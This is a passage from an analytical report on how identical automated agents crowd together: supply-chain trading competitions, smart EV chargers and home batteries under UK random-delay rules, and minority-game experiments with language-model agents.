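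There is also an equilibrium in which all four agents order early with the same probability *p*. Each agent then has 3*p* early buyers among its rivals on average, so it expects to earn 8 − 18*p* by waiting and 13 − 24*p* by ordering early. The two are equal when *p* is 5/6, and every agent then loses 7 on average. Each would have made 8 if all four had waited.

### The equilibrium with and without blocking

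Estelle and colleagues built their table from two versions of Deep Maize. One ordered in bulk on the first day, and the other treated that day like any other. Six agents can form seven mixes of the two versions, and if one agent is a blocker, the remaining five can form six. The researchers simulated at least 30 games for each of these 13 mixes, or at least 390 in total, and each game took about an hour.

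Without a blocker, each additional early buyer reduced the six agents' combined profit by an average of $20.9 million. The only equilibrium in which no agent chose at random had four early buyers and two ordinary agents. An agent therefore earned more by ordering early as long as no more than three of its five rivals did the same. In the equilibrium where all six agents ordered early with the same probability, that probability was 82%, and the average agent lost $9.59 million.

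These figures allow a rough estimate of how profits changed with the number of early buyers. A fall of $20.9 million in the combined profit is about $3.5 million per agent. At odds of 82% there are 4.92 early buyers on average, so a straight line through the loss of $9.59 million gives the following:

| Early buyers among six agents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated average profit ($ million) | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.6 | −2.9 | −6.4 | −9.9 | −13.4 |

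With a blocker in the market, whether the other agents ordered early made little difference. The number of early buyers no longer had a significant effect on combined profit, and there were equilibria with zero, two and four early buyers. In two equilibria, all the other agents ordered early with the same probability, either 3% or 99%, and average profits were $5.92 million and $7.01 million respectively. Both are close to the $7.5 million estimated for a market in which nobody orders early. The most an agent could gain by switching strategy, whatever probability the group used, was $10.6 million without a blocker and $0.97 million with one.

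Self-interested agents would also choose to block. When Estelle and colleagues made blocking a third option, four of the 28 possible mixes of choices were equilibria, and each had between one and three blockers. In the equilibrium where every agent chose at random with the same odds, each agent blocked 58% of the time.

In *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game*, the journal version of the study, Wellman, Estelle and colleagues (2005) write that the 2003 field was heading for a "self destructive, mutually unprofitable equilibrium". The simulations support this, but only for the strategies they included. An agent that never bought or sold anything would have finished with zero instead of losing $9.59 million. The unprofitable outcome would therefore no longer be an equilibrium if agents could sit out, or buy early only when demand was likely to be high. The same is true of the invented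 table. But even with these options, agents would still have a reason to order early when the others were waiting, so restraint would not be stable.

### A different problem from crowding into one hotel

The agents in the toy hotel market lost because they failed to spread out, and choosing at random was enough to make them profitable. In the component market, the agents can reach an equilibrium and still lose. Choosing at random doesn't fix this, because the random equilibrium also has an average loss. A correct price forecast doesn't help either, because an agent that knows its rivals will order early also knows that components will be expensive later, which is a good reason to order early itself. Better forecasts of customer demand would help the agents avoid buying too much in a bad year, but an agent that left cheap components for its rivals would still be giving up a profit.

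Identical manufacturers can all do well by following the same fixed rule, which is to wait before buying. This isn't possible in the hotel market, where a fixed rule would send identical agents to the same hotel. If one person controlled all four manufacturers in the example, each could make 8 without having to act differently from the others. If they have different owners, however, one manufacturer can buy early and make 13 while the others' profits fall to 2, which gives the other owners a reason to copy it.

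The two problems can also occur together. If all four manufacturers order early, which is the worst outcome, any one of them would gain by waiting. The fourth early order is therefore a failure to spread out, but correcting it would still leave three early buyers.

### Making early orders more expensive

For 2004, the organisers changed the suppliers' pricing rule, divided the customer market into segments and added a storage charge. Agents kept ordering heavily on the first day of the qualifying games, so the organisers raised the storage charge fivefold. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman found in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that first-day orders in games without blocking were still 14% higher than in 2003.

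The team used simulations to test whether any storage charge would have worked. Each agent was a version of Deep Maize that multiplied a standard first-day order by 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5. Over six months, the team ran 2,670 games with annual storage charges from zero to 200%. There were too many possible mixes of agents to test them all, so they explored about a tenth and looked for mixes in which no agent was known to gain more than $2.5 million by switching to another version.

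Higher storage charges reduced early orders, but not by enough. At 100%, the average rate in the tournament, agents in the most stable mixes still ordered between about a third and a half of the suppliers' capacity on the first day. Kiekintveld and colleagues wanted to reduce this to below about a fifth, and their first results suggested that a charge of 320% would be enough. When they simulated that charge, the agents still ordered about a third and almost always lost money. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006) concluded in *Empirical Mechanism Design* that no reasonable storage charge would have been likely to work. Such a charge is poorly targeted because it also applies to the stock that a manufacturer needs for its normal business.

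Blocking returned in the 2004 final but helped the competing agents less. FreeAgent, which won, bought processors early but blocked its rivals' orders for the other, cheaper components. Three rivals placed large orders the next day, when most of the capacity was free again and prices were still reasonably low. Deep Maize, which had no such backup plan, ended up with more than 12,000 unsold processors per game on average, partly because it lacked the other parts to use them, and lost $5.12 million. The early buyers in the 2003 simulations placed bulk orders only on the first day, so those results may overstate how well blocking protects a market once agents have learned to expect it.

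*Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* (Collins, Ketter and Sadeh, 2010) describes a broader revision for 2005, which made suppliers hold back about half of their future capacity for later orders. Suppliers also charged higher prices to agents that declined too many offers, which discouraged blocking. Collins and colleagues, who helped to run the competition, judged from the games in the following years that these changes had removed the opportunities to subvert it.

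The revision also set average customer demand below what six factories could produce at full capacity. Agents that simply kept their factories busy now flooded the market with computers, and destructive price wars were common in the early rounds of 2005. The price wars stopped once the tournament had eliminated those agents.

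## Home batteries and car chargers that all choose the cheapest hour

Home appliances can all buy electricity at the cheapest hour each night, much as the manufacturers in the supply game rushed to buy components on the cheapest day. Power is cheap at some hours because few people are using it, so a controller that charges a car or home battery then saves its owner money. In *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a consultation on new rules for such appliances, the UK government estimates that drivers who charge at home can typically save about £330 this way. But if thousands of homes run the same controller on the same price forecast, they all switch on together and raise demand in the hour that was cheap because demand was low.

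### A street with a hundred electric cars

Suppose a street has 100 homes, each with one electric car that needs an hour of charging at 7 kilowatts (kW). The drivers get home between 5 pm and 9 pm and don't need their cars until morning. The table shows the street's total load in kW if the cars charge on arrival, if identical controllers all pick the hour with the lowest load, and if the cars divide the night's hours among themselves.

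| Hour starting | Without cars | Charging on arrival | All in the cheapest hour | Spread over the night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pm | 120 | 295 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 pm | 150 | 395 | 150 | 150 |
| 7 pm | 140 | 315 | 140 | 140 |
| 8 pm | 120 | 225 | 120 | 120 |
| Midnight | 50 | 50 | 50 | 183 |
| 1 am | 45 | 45 | 45 | 185 |
| 2 am | 40 | 40 | 40 | 180 |
| 3 am | 35 | 35 | 735 | 182 |
| 4 am | 45 | 45 | 45 | 185 |

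The controllers replace the evening peak of 395 kW with a peak of 735 kW at 3 am. If the cars spread their charging across the night, the peak would be 185 kW.

If the tariff fixes the price of each hour in advance, the drivers still pay the low rate and have no reason to change, while the supplier and the network bear the cost of the new peak. If prices follow the previous night's load, 3 am becomes the most expensive hour and all the cars switch to charging at 2 am. The night after that, they switch back to 3 am, like the agents in the toy hotel market that forecast prices from the last round.

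In *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid* (2011), Ramchurn, Vytelingum and colleagues at the University of Southampton simulated 500 homes under three kinds of pricing. Each home had an agent that scheduled its washing machine, dryer and heating. With a fixed price, demand was high in the morning and evening, when people were at home. With a day rate and a cheaper night rate, a new peak appeared during the cheap hours. Prices that changed every half hour, announced just before each period began, were more accurate but also produced new peaks, because all the homes responded to a low price in the same way and switched on their devices at once.

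### Batteries that move a little at a time

A home can divide its electricity demand between hours, whereas a hotel client has to stay in either the Grand or the Inn. A battery can charge a little now and a little later, so identical batteries can share the cheap hours even when they all do the same thing.

Suppose each home uses 0.5 kW during one night hour and 1.5 kW during one evening hour, and has a lossless battery that holds 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh). If every battery charges fully at night and empties in the evening, the load per home becomes 2.5 kW at night and −0.5 kW in the evening, when the homes export power. Evening power is then cheaper, so the next day the controllers charge the batteries in the evening and empty them at night, which raises the evening load to 3.5 kW. If each battery had moved only 0.5 kWh from night to evening, both loads would have been 1 kW.

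A controller that takes prices as given won't find this solution on its own. Whenever one hour is even slightly cheaper, its best plan is to buy as much as possible in that hour. When prices are equal, every plan costs the same, so the controller has no reason to keep to its share.

The Southampton group's remedy was to make each controller move only part of the way towards its best plan. If *s* is the amount a home now shifts from evening to night and *s*\* is the amount that would be best at the predicted prices, the next day's amount is

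new *s* = *s* + *β*(*s*\* − *s*)

where *β* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. This is called the Widrow–Hoff rule. In the example, *s*\* is 2 kWh when night power is cheaper and −2 kWh when evening power is cheaper. With *β* = 0.1, a home that starts at zero shifts 0.2, 0.38 and then 0.54 kWh. That is slightly too much, so the next step takes it back to 0.29. From then on *s* stays between 0.25 and 0.65, and neither load exceeds 1.25 kW. A *β* of 0.02 is slower but keeps both loads below about 1.05 kW.

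The group first used the rule for home batteries, in *Agent-Based Micro-Storage Management for the Smart Grid*, by Vytelingum, Voice and colleagues (2010). According to Ramchurn and colleagues, its game-theoretic analysis predicted that, with enough storage, the batteries would eventually flatten the electricity price, and that this would be the best outcome for the homes as a whole.

In a follow-up, *Decentralised Control of Micro-Storage in the Smart Grid* (2011), Voice, Vytelingum and colleagues had the supplier adapt its prices as well, and proved that the resulting feedback between prices and batteries was stable. In simulations based on UK grid data, batteries with an average capacity of 10 kWh saved their owners up to 16% of their energy costs.

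### One home in twenty reconsiders each day

Small steps are less useful for an appliance that has to run in one go. Ramchurn and colleagues applied the same rule to the number of half-hours by which a home delays its washing machine. If the best delay is five hours and *β* is 0.1, the home starts with a delay of half an hour. But if every home began at the same time and moved by the same steps, the washing machines would still all run together, at an hour that slowly changed. The simulation avoided this by drawing each home's preferred times and wash lengths at random.

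For heating, the group broke the symmetry directly by having each home recalculate its schedule each day with probability *α*. At *α* = 0.05, about one home in twenty recalculated on any given day, and the rest kept their old schedules even if prices had changed.

The street of electric cars shows why this helps. Suppose the cars choose between two equally good hours, and all of them start in the first. Each day, a share *α* of them reconsider and pick the hour that was less crowded the day before. Once the pattern settles, the two hours take turns at being busier. Let *h* be the share of cars in the busier one. The next day (1 − *α*)*h* of the cars are still there, and it is the quieter hour. The day after that, a share *α* of the other cars join them, which brings the total back to *h*:

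(1 − *α*)*h* + *α*[1 − (1 − *α*)*h*] = *h*

The solution is *h* = 1/(2 − *α*). If every car reconsiders daily, *h* is 1 and the whole street switches back and forth between the hours. At *α* = 0.2 the busier hour has 56% of the cars, and at *α* = 0.05 it has 51%. The original crowd takes longer to break up at the lower rate, 14 days instead of 4. With a million 7 kW chargers, *α* = 0.05 still puts about 90 megawatts (MW) more in the busier hour than an even split would, so the right rate may depend on the number of copies.

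The Southampton simulations showed the same trade-off. They covered 5,000 homes, based on average winter consumption across Britain's 26 million households, and prices rose steeply with demand. The measure of success was the load factor, average power divided by peak power, which is 1 for a flat load.

| Behaviour of the homes | Load factor | Peak as a multiple of average load |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agents adapted | 0.60 | 1.67 |
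| All reconsider heating every day (*α* = 1) | about 0.55 | 1.82 |
| One in twenty reconsiders (*α* = 0.05) | close to 0.76 | about 1.32 |
| Estimated optimum under central control | 0.76 | 1.32 |

When all the agents reconsidered daily, the grid was worse off than if none had adapted. With *α* = 0.05, peak household demand fell by up to 17%. Carbon emissions fell by up to 6%, because the grid needed fewer of the dirtier power stations that run only at peak times. About 7% of the homes had electric heating. When Ramchurn and colleagues raised that share to 25%, total demand rose, but the agents cut the peak by 22%.

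The optimum is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers' computer ran out of memory when they tried to solve the central problem for more than 75 homes, so they extrapolated the figure for 5,000. They published results for different values of *α* but not of *β*, so it is hard to tell how much each rule contributed.

It is also unclear whether owners would keep a slow controller. The study found that homes with an agent always saved more than homes without one, however many others had one, and concluded that everyone would eventually adopt it. But it did not test a home with a faster agent. In the two-hour example, a single car that can switch hours every day does better than its neighbours while they are still gradually leaving the crowded hour, because it moves to the empty hour at once. After the pattern settles, it does slightly worse, because the hour that was quieter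 one day is always busier the next. A faster controller therefore helps its owner mainly after a change, such as a new tariff, which is also when large numbers of them would do the most damage.

### A random delay required by law

In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require charge points to wait for a random time before they act. The rule has applied since 30 June 2022 to new charge points sold for homes and workplaces, but not to public ones or to rapid chargers of 50 kW or more.

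By default, the delay is between 0 and 600 seconds (ten minutes). The charge point picks a new delay, to the nearest second, each time it would otherwise start charging or change its charging rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, with a remotely adjustable maximum, in case a later law requires longer delays.

In *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (2022), which enforces the regulations, warns that many charge points could switch at the same moment when a cheap tariff begins or power returns after a cut. The sudden rise or fall in demand could destabilise the grid.

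The delay does not apply if the user cancels it, for instance because they need the car soon, or if another device, such as a smart meter, has already added an equivalent delay. It also does not apply when a charge point is helping to balance the grid under remote control, which requires a quick response. The office also said it did not currently intend to enforce the delay when a charge point was drawing on the home's own solar panels or battery, or slowing down to stay within the home's connection limit.

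Another part of the 2021 Regulations makes chargers more likely to start at the same time. Unless a charge point comes with an agreement such as a time-of-use tariff, its factory settings must prevent it from charging between 8 am and 11 am or between 4 pm and 10 pm on weekdays. Owners can change these hours, but many chargers left on similar defaults could start at 10 pm, while those on a tariff could start when its cheap rate begins. The law thus moves demand out of the evening peak and relies on the random delay to make demand rise more gradually at other times.

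### A gentler slope to the same peak

Suppose a million cars are due to start charging at midnight, each at 7 kW for one hour. Without a delay, demand jumps by 7,000 MW at once. With random delays of up to ten minutes, it rises by about 700 MW a minute, which gives the grid time to respond. By ten past midnight, however, all the cars are charging and the extra demand has reached 7,000 MW. It stays there until 1 am, then falls over the next ten minutes.

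If each charge lasts a time *D* and the delays are spread evenly over a window *W*, the largest share of cars charging at once is *D*/*W*, or all of them if *D* is longer than *W*. With one-hour charges, even the 30-minute maximum leaves the peak unchanged. A two-hour window would halve the peak.

A random delay of up to ten minutes averages five minutes, so it moves one-twelfth of the energy from the first hour into the second. On the street of 100 cars, this would reduce the extra energy used between 3 am and 4 am from 700 kWh to about 642 kWh. The ideal plan would use 147 kWh in that hour. To come close to that, most of the cars would have to choose a different hour, whether by reconsidering at random, by moving in smaller steps or by following instructions from someone who can see the total.

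The delay works much better after a power cut, when the immediate danger is that everything restarts in the same second. It needs no price forecast or learning, and it works even if every charger runs the same program, as long as their random numbers differ.

### Testing the delay and extending it to batteries

That last condition is hard to check. In *A Study on Developing Options for Assessing Compliance*, the testing company TÜV SÜD (2025) described its 2022 tests of two chargers still in development. One had no random delay yet. The other delayed scheduled charges but not those a user started by hand, and it didn't show when a delay was under way, so the testers couldn't measure the delay.

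They had planned to use a runs test, which checks whether a series of delays looks random, but it only tests how one charger behaves over time. If a manufacturer gave the random number generator in every unit the same starting value, each charger could pass and they would still all switch on together.

Some manufacturers told TÜV SÜD that their chargers let the user, or a third party, turn the delay off. Others planned to add a random delay at the end of charging too, because a sudden drop in demand can be as harmful as a spike.

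The UK government's December 2025 consultation proposed to close the first gap by letting users cancel the delay for one charging session but not permanently. The new rules would replace the 2021 Regulations. They would also extend a random delay of up to ten minutes to home batteries that respond to remote signals and to many kinds of electric heating, because these could also switch on together. The government expected the first changes for charge points to take effect in the last quarter of 2026, depending on Parliament's timetable, and set 31 December 2027 as the start date for batteries and heating. The manufacturers' trade body BEAMA (2026) objected that the rules could not be put into practice as drafted and called for changes that would keep costs down for consumers.

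The proposals would also exempt any device that is following instructions from a load controller, a company that manages many appliances remotely. Such a company could start 19 of the street's cars at midnight, 20 at 1 am and so on, which the random delay can't do. But it could also start every car in its fleet with one signal, and the exemption would remove the delay that now makes the jump in demand more gradual. The UK government therefore plans to license load controllers, on condition that they manage these delays without endangering the grid.

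## What a better model is worth when its rivals run it too

Drivers who charge their cars at home don't need to outdo their neighbours, because everyone can save money if the cars charge at different times of night. Traders and bidders do compete, and some may pay for a stronger language model, expecting it to beat their rivals' agents. If the rivals then buy the same model, the advantage may disappear or even become a disadvantage. Researchers have studied this with a simple game in which agents choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win.

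### A forecast that everyone cannot share

The game grew out of a problem about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursday nights. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people deciding each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. People can't consult one another and know only how many came in past weeks. A forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because all 100 go if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd.

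Arthur simulated 100 people, each with a handful of forecasting rules drawn at random from a stock of several dozen. If 35 people came last week, one rule might predict 35 again, while another might predict 65, the mirror image around 50. Each person acted on whichever of their own rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance rose and fell from week to week but averaged 60. If most people had expected a crowd for a long time, few would have come, so the rules that predicted low numbers would have been accurate and people would have switched to them.

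This depends on people having different rules. Arthur noted that if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week. He left readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules, but it follows from his model that they would all find the same rule most accurate, and so would all go or all stay at home. The Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*, a later account of the work, adds that the results hold as long as the forecasts are reasonably diverse.

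### The minority game

In 1997, Challet and Zhang reduced the problem to a "minority game" in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players choose side A or side B at the same time, and the side with fewer players wins. Players know only which side won the last few rounds. Each player has a few fixed tables that list a choice for every possible sequence of recent winners, and uses the table that would have scored best so far.

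In one version, a copy of the best player regularly replaced the worst. When each copy could swap one of its tables for a new one, the players gradually learned to divide more evenly. When the copies were exact, they eventually filled the whole population, attendance swung widely, and Challet and Zhang saw "tremendous waste". A player that had beaten a varied field did badly among its own copies, and the designers of ATTac-2000 later predicted the same for their program.

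Researchers measure these swings by their volatility. They count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, then add up the choices in a round to get the net vote. They calculate the variance of the net vote across rounds, which is its average squared distance from the mean, and divide it by the number of players, *N*, to get the volatility per agent.

A fair coin flip scored as +1 or −1 is always 1 away from its average of zero, so its variance is 1. The variances of independent choices add, so *N* coin-flippers have a total variance of *N* and a volatility per agent of 1. If 11 players always split six to five, the net vote is always +1 or −1, and the volatility is 1/11, or about 0.09. If all 11 always choose the same side, and choose each side equally often, the net vote is always +11 or −11, and the volatility is 121/11 = 11.

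When each side is equally popular on average and every pair of agents has the same correlation *ρ* between its choices, the volatility is

1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*

With a correlation of 0.16, this is 2.6 for 11 agents but 17 for 101, so a mild tendency to agree does much more damage in a large group.

Players that learn can do better or worse than coin-flippers. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo gave 101 players two tables each. With a memory of six rounds, the players divided more evenly than coin-flippers. With a much shorter memory they did far worse, because so few different tables are possible that many players use similar ones. Suppose A wins after a certain history. Every table that recommends A after that history gains a point, so the next time that history occurs, about three-quarters of the players in a large population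 choose A. Only players whose tables both recommend B choose B, so A loses.

In *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game*, Johnson, Hui and colleagues mixed players who remembered the last three rounds with players who remembered the last six, in a group of 101. The long-memory players won more than half their rounds on average, but only when they made up about 55% of the group or less. When only one short-memory player was left, it won as often as the average long-memory player, so a longer memory was by then neither an advantage nor a disadvantage.

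### How many copies it takes to lose the advantage

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) works out when a stronger language model should lose its advantage in this game. The population contains ordinary and strong agents, and winners score 1 while losers score −1. After any given history, the ordinary agents lean slightly towards one side, say A, and each chooses it with probability ½ + *e*. A strong agent plays against this lean, choosing B with probability *q*.

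Suppose *e* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.8. Ordinary agents then choose A 60% of the time, and strong agents choose B 80% of the time. The table shows what happens in a population large enough for chance to be unimportant.

| Share of strong agents | Share of all agents choosing A | Winning side | Average score of a strong agent | Average score of an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | B | +0.6 | −0.2 |
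| 25% | 50% | Evenly balanced | – | – |
| 50% | 40% | A | −0.6 | +0.2 |

When 10% of the agents are strong, the ordinary agents still determine which side is crowded. At 50%, the strong agents choose B so reliably that they crowd it themselves and lose.

The balancing point follows from how much each agent adds to A's lead over B. An ordinary agent adds (½ + *e*) − (½ − *e*) = 2*e* on average, and a strong agent subtracts *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1. If a share *f* of the agents are strong, A's expected lead per agent is

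2*e*(1 − *f*) − (2*q* − 1)*f*

This is zero when *f* reaches the threshold

*f*\* = 2*e* / (2*e* + 2*q* − 1)

In the example, *f*\* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

The formula implies that the advantage ends sooner when the ordinary agents are harder to predict, because fewer agents playing against a small lean are enough to cancel it. It also ends sooner when the strong model is more reliable. With *e* still at 0.1, a model that plays against the lean 60% of the time keeps its advantage until half the population uses it, but a perfectly reliable model loses it once 17% of the population uses it.

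### Sharing the winning side

Beyond the threshold, the outcome depends on how the strong agents respond to one another. Chong and colleagues compare two extremes. In one, the herding benchmark, every strong agent keeps playing against the lean, however many others do the same. A strong agent's lead over an ordinary one switches from +0.8 to −0.8 at the threshold. In a small population, chance makes the change more gradual.

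In the sharing benchmark, the strong agents divide themselves between the two sides as well as they can. Suppose 50 of every 100 agents are strong. Of the 50 ordinary agents, 20 choose B, so 30 strong agents can join them before B stops being the less crowded side. Those 30 win and the other 20 lose, so the strong agents average (30 − 20)/50 = +0.2. The ordinary agents average −0.2, so the strong agents lead by 0.4. In general, the lead beyond the threshold is 2*e*/*f*, which shrinks as the strong model spreads but never becomes negative.

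The strong model's reliability *q* does not appear in this expression. Once there are enough strong agents to fill the winning side, a better forecast cannot produce a higher score, even with perfect sharing.

Sharing is also difficult to arrange. No strong agent on the losing side gains by moving, because one more agent would make B the crowded side. But some strong agents have to accept the losing side in each round, and they have no way to decide which ones, just like the eight copies choosing between two hotels.

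Coin flips can solve this problem, but only if the agents use the right number of them. Suppose a strong agent replaces its choice with a fair coin flip a share *r* of the time. It now subtracts only (1 − *r*)(2*q* − 1) from A's lead, so B remains the less crowded side as long as *r* is greater than

1 − 2*e*(1 − *f*) / ((2*q* − 1)*f*)

The table uses the same values of *e* and *q* as before, and all scores are those of a strong agent.

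| Share of strong agents | Score without coin flips | Score if half of choices are coin flips | Coin-flip rate needed to avoid a loss | Best score, just above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.6 | +0.3 | None | +0.6 |
| 30% | −0.6 | +0.3 | 22% | +0.47 |
| 50% | −0.6 | −0.3 | 67% | +0.20 |
| 80% | −0.6 | −0.3 | 92% | +0.05 |

If the agents flip coins at a fixed rate of 50%, the share of strong agents at which they start to lose rises only from 25% to 40%. This halves their losses beyond that point, but also halves their winnings when strong agents are rare. To stay profitable at every share, they must flip coins more often as more agents use the model. When nearly all of them use it, they can avoid a loss only by ignoring its advice almost entirely, and they gain almost nothing.

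In practice, an agent may not know how many others run its model, but it could respond to its own results instead. *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game* (Reents, Metzler and Kinzel, 2000) analyses identical players who stay on their side after a win and switch with probability *p* after a loss. If *p* is fixed at 0.4, the busier side attracts 1/(2 − *p*) of a large population, or 62.5%, the same formula as for electric cars that reconsider their charging hour at random. With 1,001 players, the volatility per agent is over 60. If *p* is instead 2/*N*, where *N* is the number of players, only about one loser switches in each round. The variance of the group's net vote is then about 6, whatever the group's size, whereas 1,001 players flipping coins would produce a variance of 1,001. Players can follow this rule without forecasting anything, though they need a rough idea of how many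 players there are to set *p*.

*Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games* (2011) describes another random rule that brings a group close to the best possible split, and shows that no player gains by deviating from the rule while everyone else follows it.

### Eleven agents and two Gemini models

Chong and colleagues tested their benchmarks in a small pilot with 11 agents. Some ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger model, and the rest ran the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent's prompt included an explanation of the game, the last three winning sides, the agent's own last three choices and scores, and its total score. The prompt did not identify the other players' models. The researchers ran each condition one to three times, with 100 rounds per run, and discarded the first 50 rounds of each run.

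They first estimated *e* and *q* from separate runs. Eleven Flash-Lite agents leaned by only 0.039, barely distinguishable from no lean. A single Pro agent among ten of them was much more predictable, with *q* at 0.737. These values put the threshold at 14% of the population, or between one and two agents out of 11. With so few rounds, the true figure could plausibly be from 7% to 25%.

The table compares Pro's measured lead over Flash-Lite with the predictions for a group of this size. One column gives the prediction if the Pro agents follow a shared rule that is unrelated to how Flash-Lite leans.

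| Pro agents out of 11 | Measured lead | Herding | Shared rule that ignores the crowd | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.11 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.28 | +0.36 |

The results don't fit the sharing benchmark. With six Pro agents, each lost an average of 0.46 points a round, while each Flash-Lite agent lost 0.13. All agents can lose on average because the larger side always loses. Eleven agents choosing by coin flip would each lose about 0.25 points a round. In the mixed groups, the correlation between any two Pro agents' choices was 0.22 to 0.25, while the correlation between Flash-Lite agents' choices was close to zero.

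The better model also did worse when every agent in the game ran it. Eleven Pro agents lost 0.40 points a round each, compared with 0.26 for eleven Flash-Lite agents. Volatility per agent was 2.59 in the Pro group and 1.00 in the Flash-Lite group, the same as for coin flips.

The pilot provides better evidence for the loss than for the advantage. Both runs with six Pro agents showed a clear loss, of 0.25 and 0.41. A single Pro agent led by 0.11, but with a standard error of 0.13, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The lone agent is also the best test of whether Pro exploits Flash-Lite's lean. A rule that ignores the crowd predicts almost no lead for a lone agent, but with more Pro agents it fits the results nearly as well as herding does. Six agents out of 11 are a majority whichever side they choose, so they lose if they all follow the same rule, whether the rule is good or bad.

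A more direct check was also inconclusive. Pro's choices went against the crowd's lean 54% of the time, between the 60% expected from herding and the 50% expected from a rule that ignores the crowd. The loss could come from sharing any predictable rule, and better forecasting may play little part. Chong and colleagues suggest testing this by replacing Pro with a middle-tier model.

They also tried to break the symmetry by giving every agent a private random number between 0 and 1 in each round, which it could use or ignore. The correlation between Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but hardly changed when there were three. This did not restore Pro's advantage. Pro's lead was −0.04 with one or two Pro agents, +0.03 with three and −0.24 with six. The loss with six was smaller than before, but that result comes from only one run.

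The agents seem to have made little use of the number. One obvious rule is to choose A when the number is below one half. Pro's choices matched this rule 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which is what we would see if it followed the rule for roughly one choice in six and chose at random otherwise. Flash-Lite agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations, but their choices matched the rule only 52% of the time. A designer could avoid this problem by having ordinary code flip the coin and override the model's choice.

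### Studies in which simple agents did better

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, concludes that model diversity and learning increase overload when resources are scarce, even though one would expect a mixture of models to help if copies lose by thinking alike. Neil Johnson also led the earlier study of players with long and short memories.

His game has seven agents and a resource that can serve between one and six of them. In each round, every agent either requests the resource or holds back. If the requests fit within the capacity, the agents that made them score 1 and the others score −1. If the requests exceed it, the scores are reversed. The agents ran small versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, early language models that can fit on a device without an internet connection. Each model received the recent numbers of requests and predicted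 the next one. The agent then made a request with a probability equal to the total probability its model gave to numbers within the capacity. In the versions with learning, an agent could also shift between following its model's forecast and doing the opposite.

When the resource could serve fewer than half the agents, Johnson found that identical agents overloaded it least often when they did not learn and most often when they did. Groups that mixed different models fell in between. When the resource could serve more than half, groups that mixed models and learned did best and almost never overloaded it. Johnson therefore advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run "identical cheap firmware", but to invest in diverse models and learning if it has five stations.

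However, the identical agents in the best group made random requests and were not copies of a language model. Johnson calculated their results by assuming that each agent requests the resource independently, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With two charging stations, each of seven cars would request a space with probability 2/7, and the stations would be overloaded 32% of the time. Identical firmware without these random draws could send all seven cars at once. The comparison therefore shows that well-chosen random numbers beat a mixture of small language models, not that identical models beat diverse ones. Among the agents that learned, the groups with different models did better than the identical group when the resource was scarce.

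Much of the remaining pattern may come from the average number of requests. Johnson started the agents in the diverse learning groups with tendencies spread evenly between always following their forecasts and always opposing them. If a forecast gives a 10% chance that there will be room, an agent that always follows it makes a request 10% of the time, and an agent that always opposes it makes a request 90% of the time. Together they average one request a round whatever the forecast, so seven agents with evenly spread tendencies make about 3.5 requests a round regardless of capacity. The table compares the overload rate of agents that each make a request half the time with that of agents whose odds of making a request match the capacity.

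| Capacity | Overload with odds matched to capacity | Overload if each agent requests half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The second column of percentages drops below the first between capacities of three and four, where Johnson found that the more elaborate agents became the better choice. At a capacity of one, his most elaborate agents overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% in the table. These agents could also form groups, or "tribes", and he explains the change by whether the tribes, typically of three agents, fit within the capacity. But independent agents that fail to adjust their demand would produce much the same pattern. Independent agents have a low overload rate at high capacities, but at a capacity of six they leave about two-fifths of the resource unused.

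Mori and Johnson (2026) played a similar game with larger commercial models in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. They made 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and a resource that could serve one or two. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players, and many had been told to behave in a certain way, such as cautiously or optimistically. With four agents and a capacity of two, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent had flipped a coin, the rate would have been 31%.

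Mori and Johnson suspect that the larger models reasoned more alike and therefore acted together. Their results for groups of three agents with the same personality prompt offer little support for this. These groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98 on a scale where 3 means that the agents' choices are uncorrelated. Their overload rates still ranged from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones. Most of the difference probably comes from how often the agents made requests.

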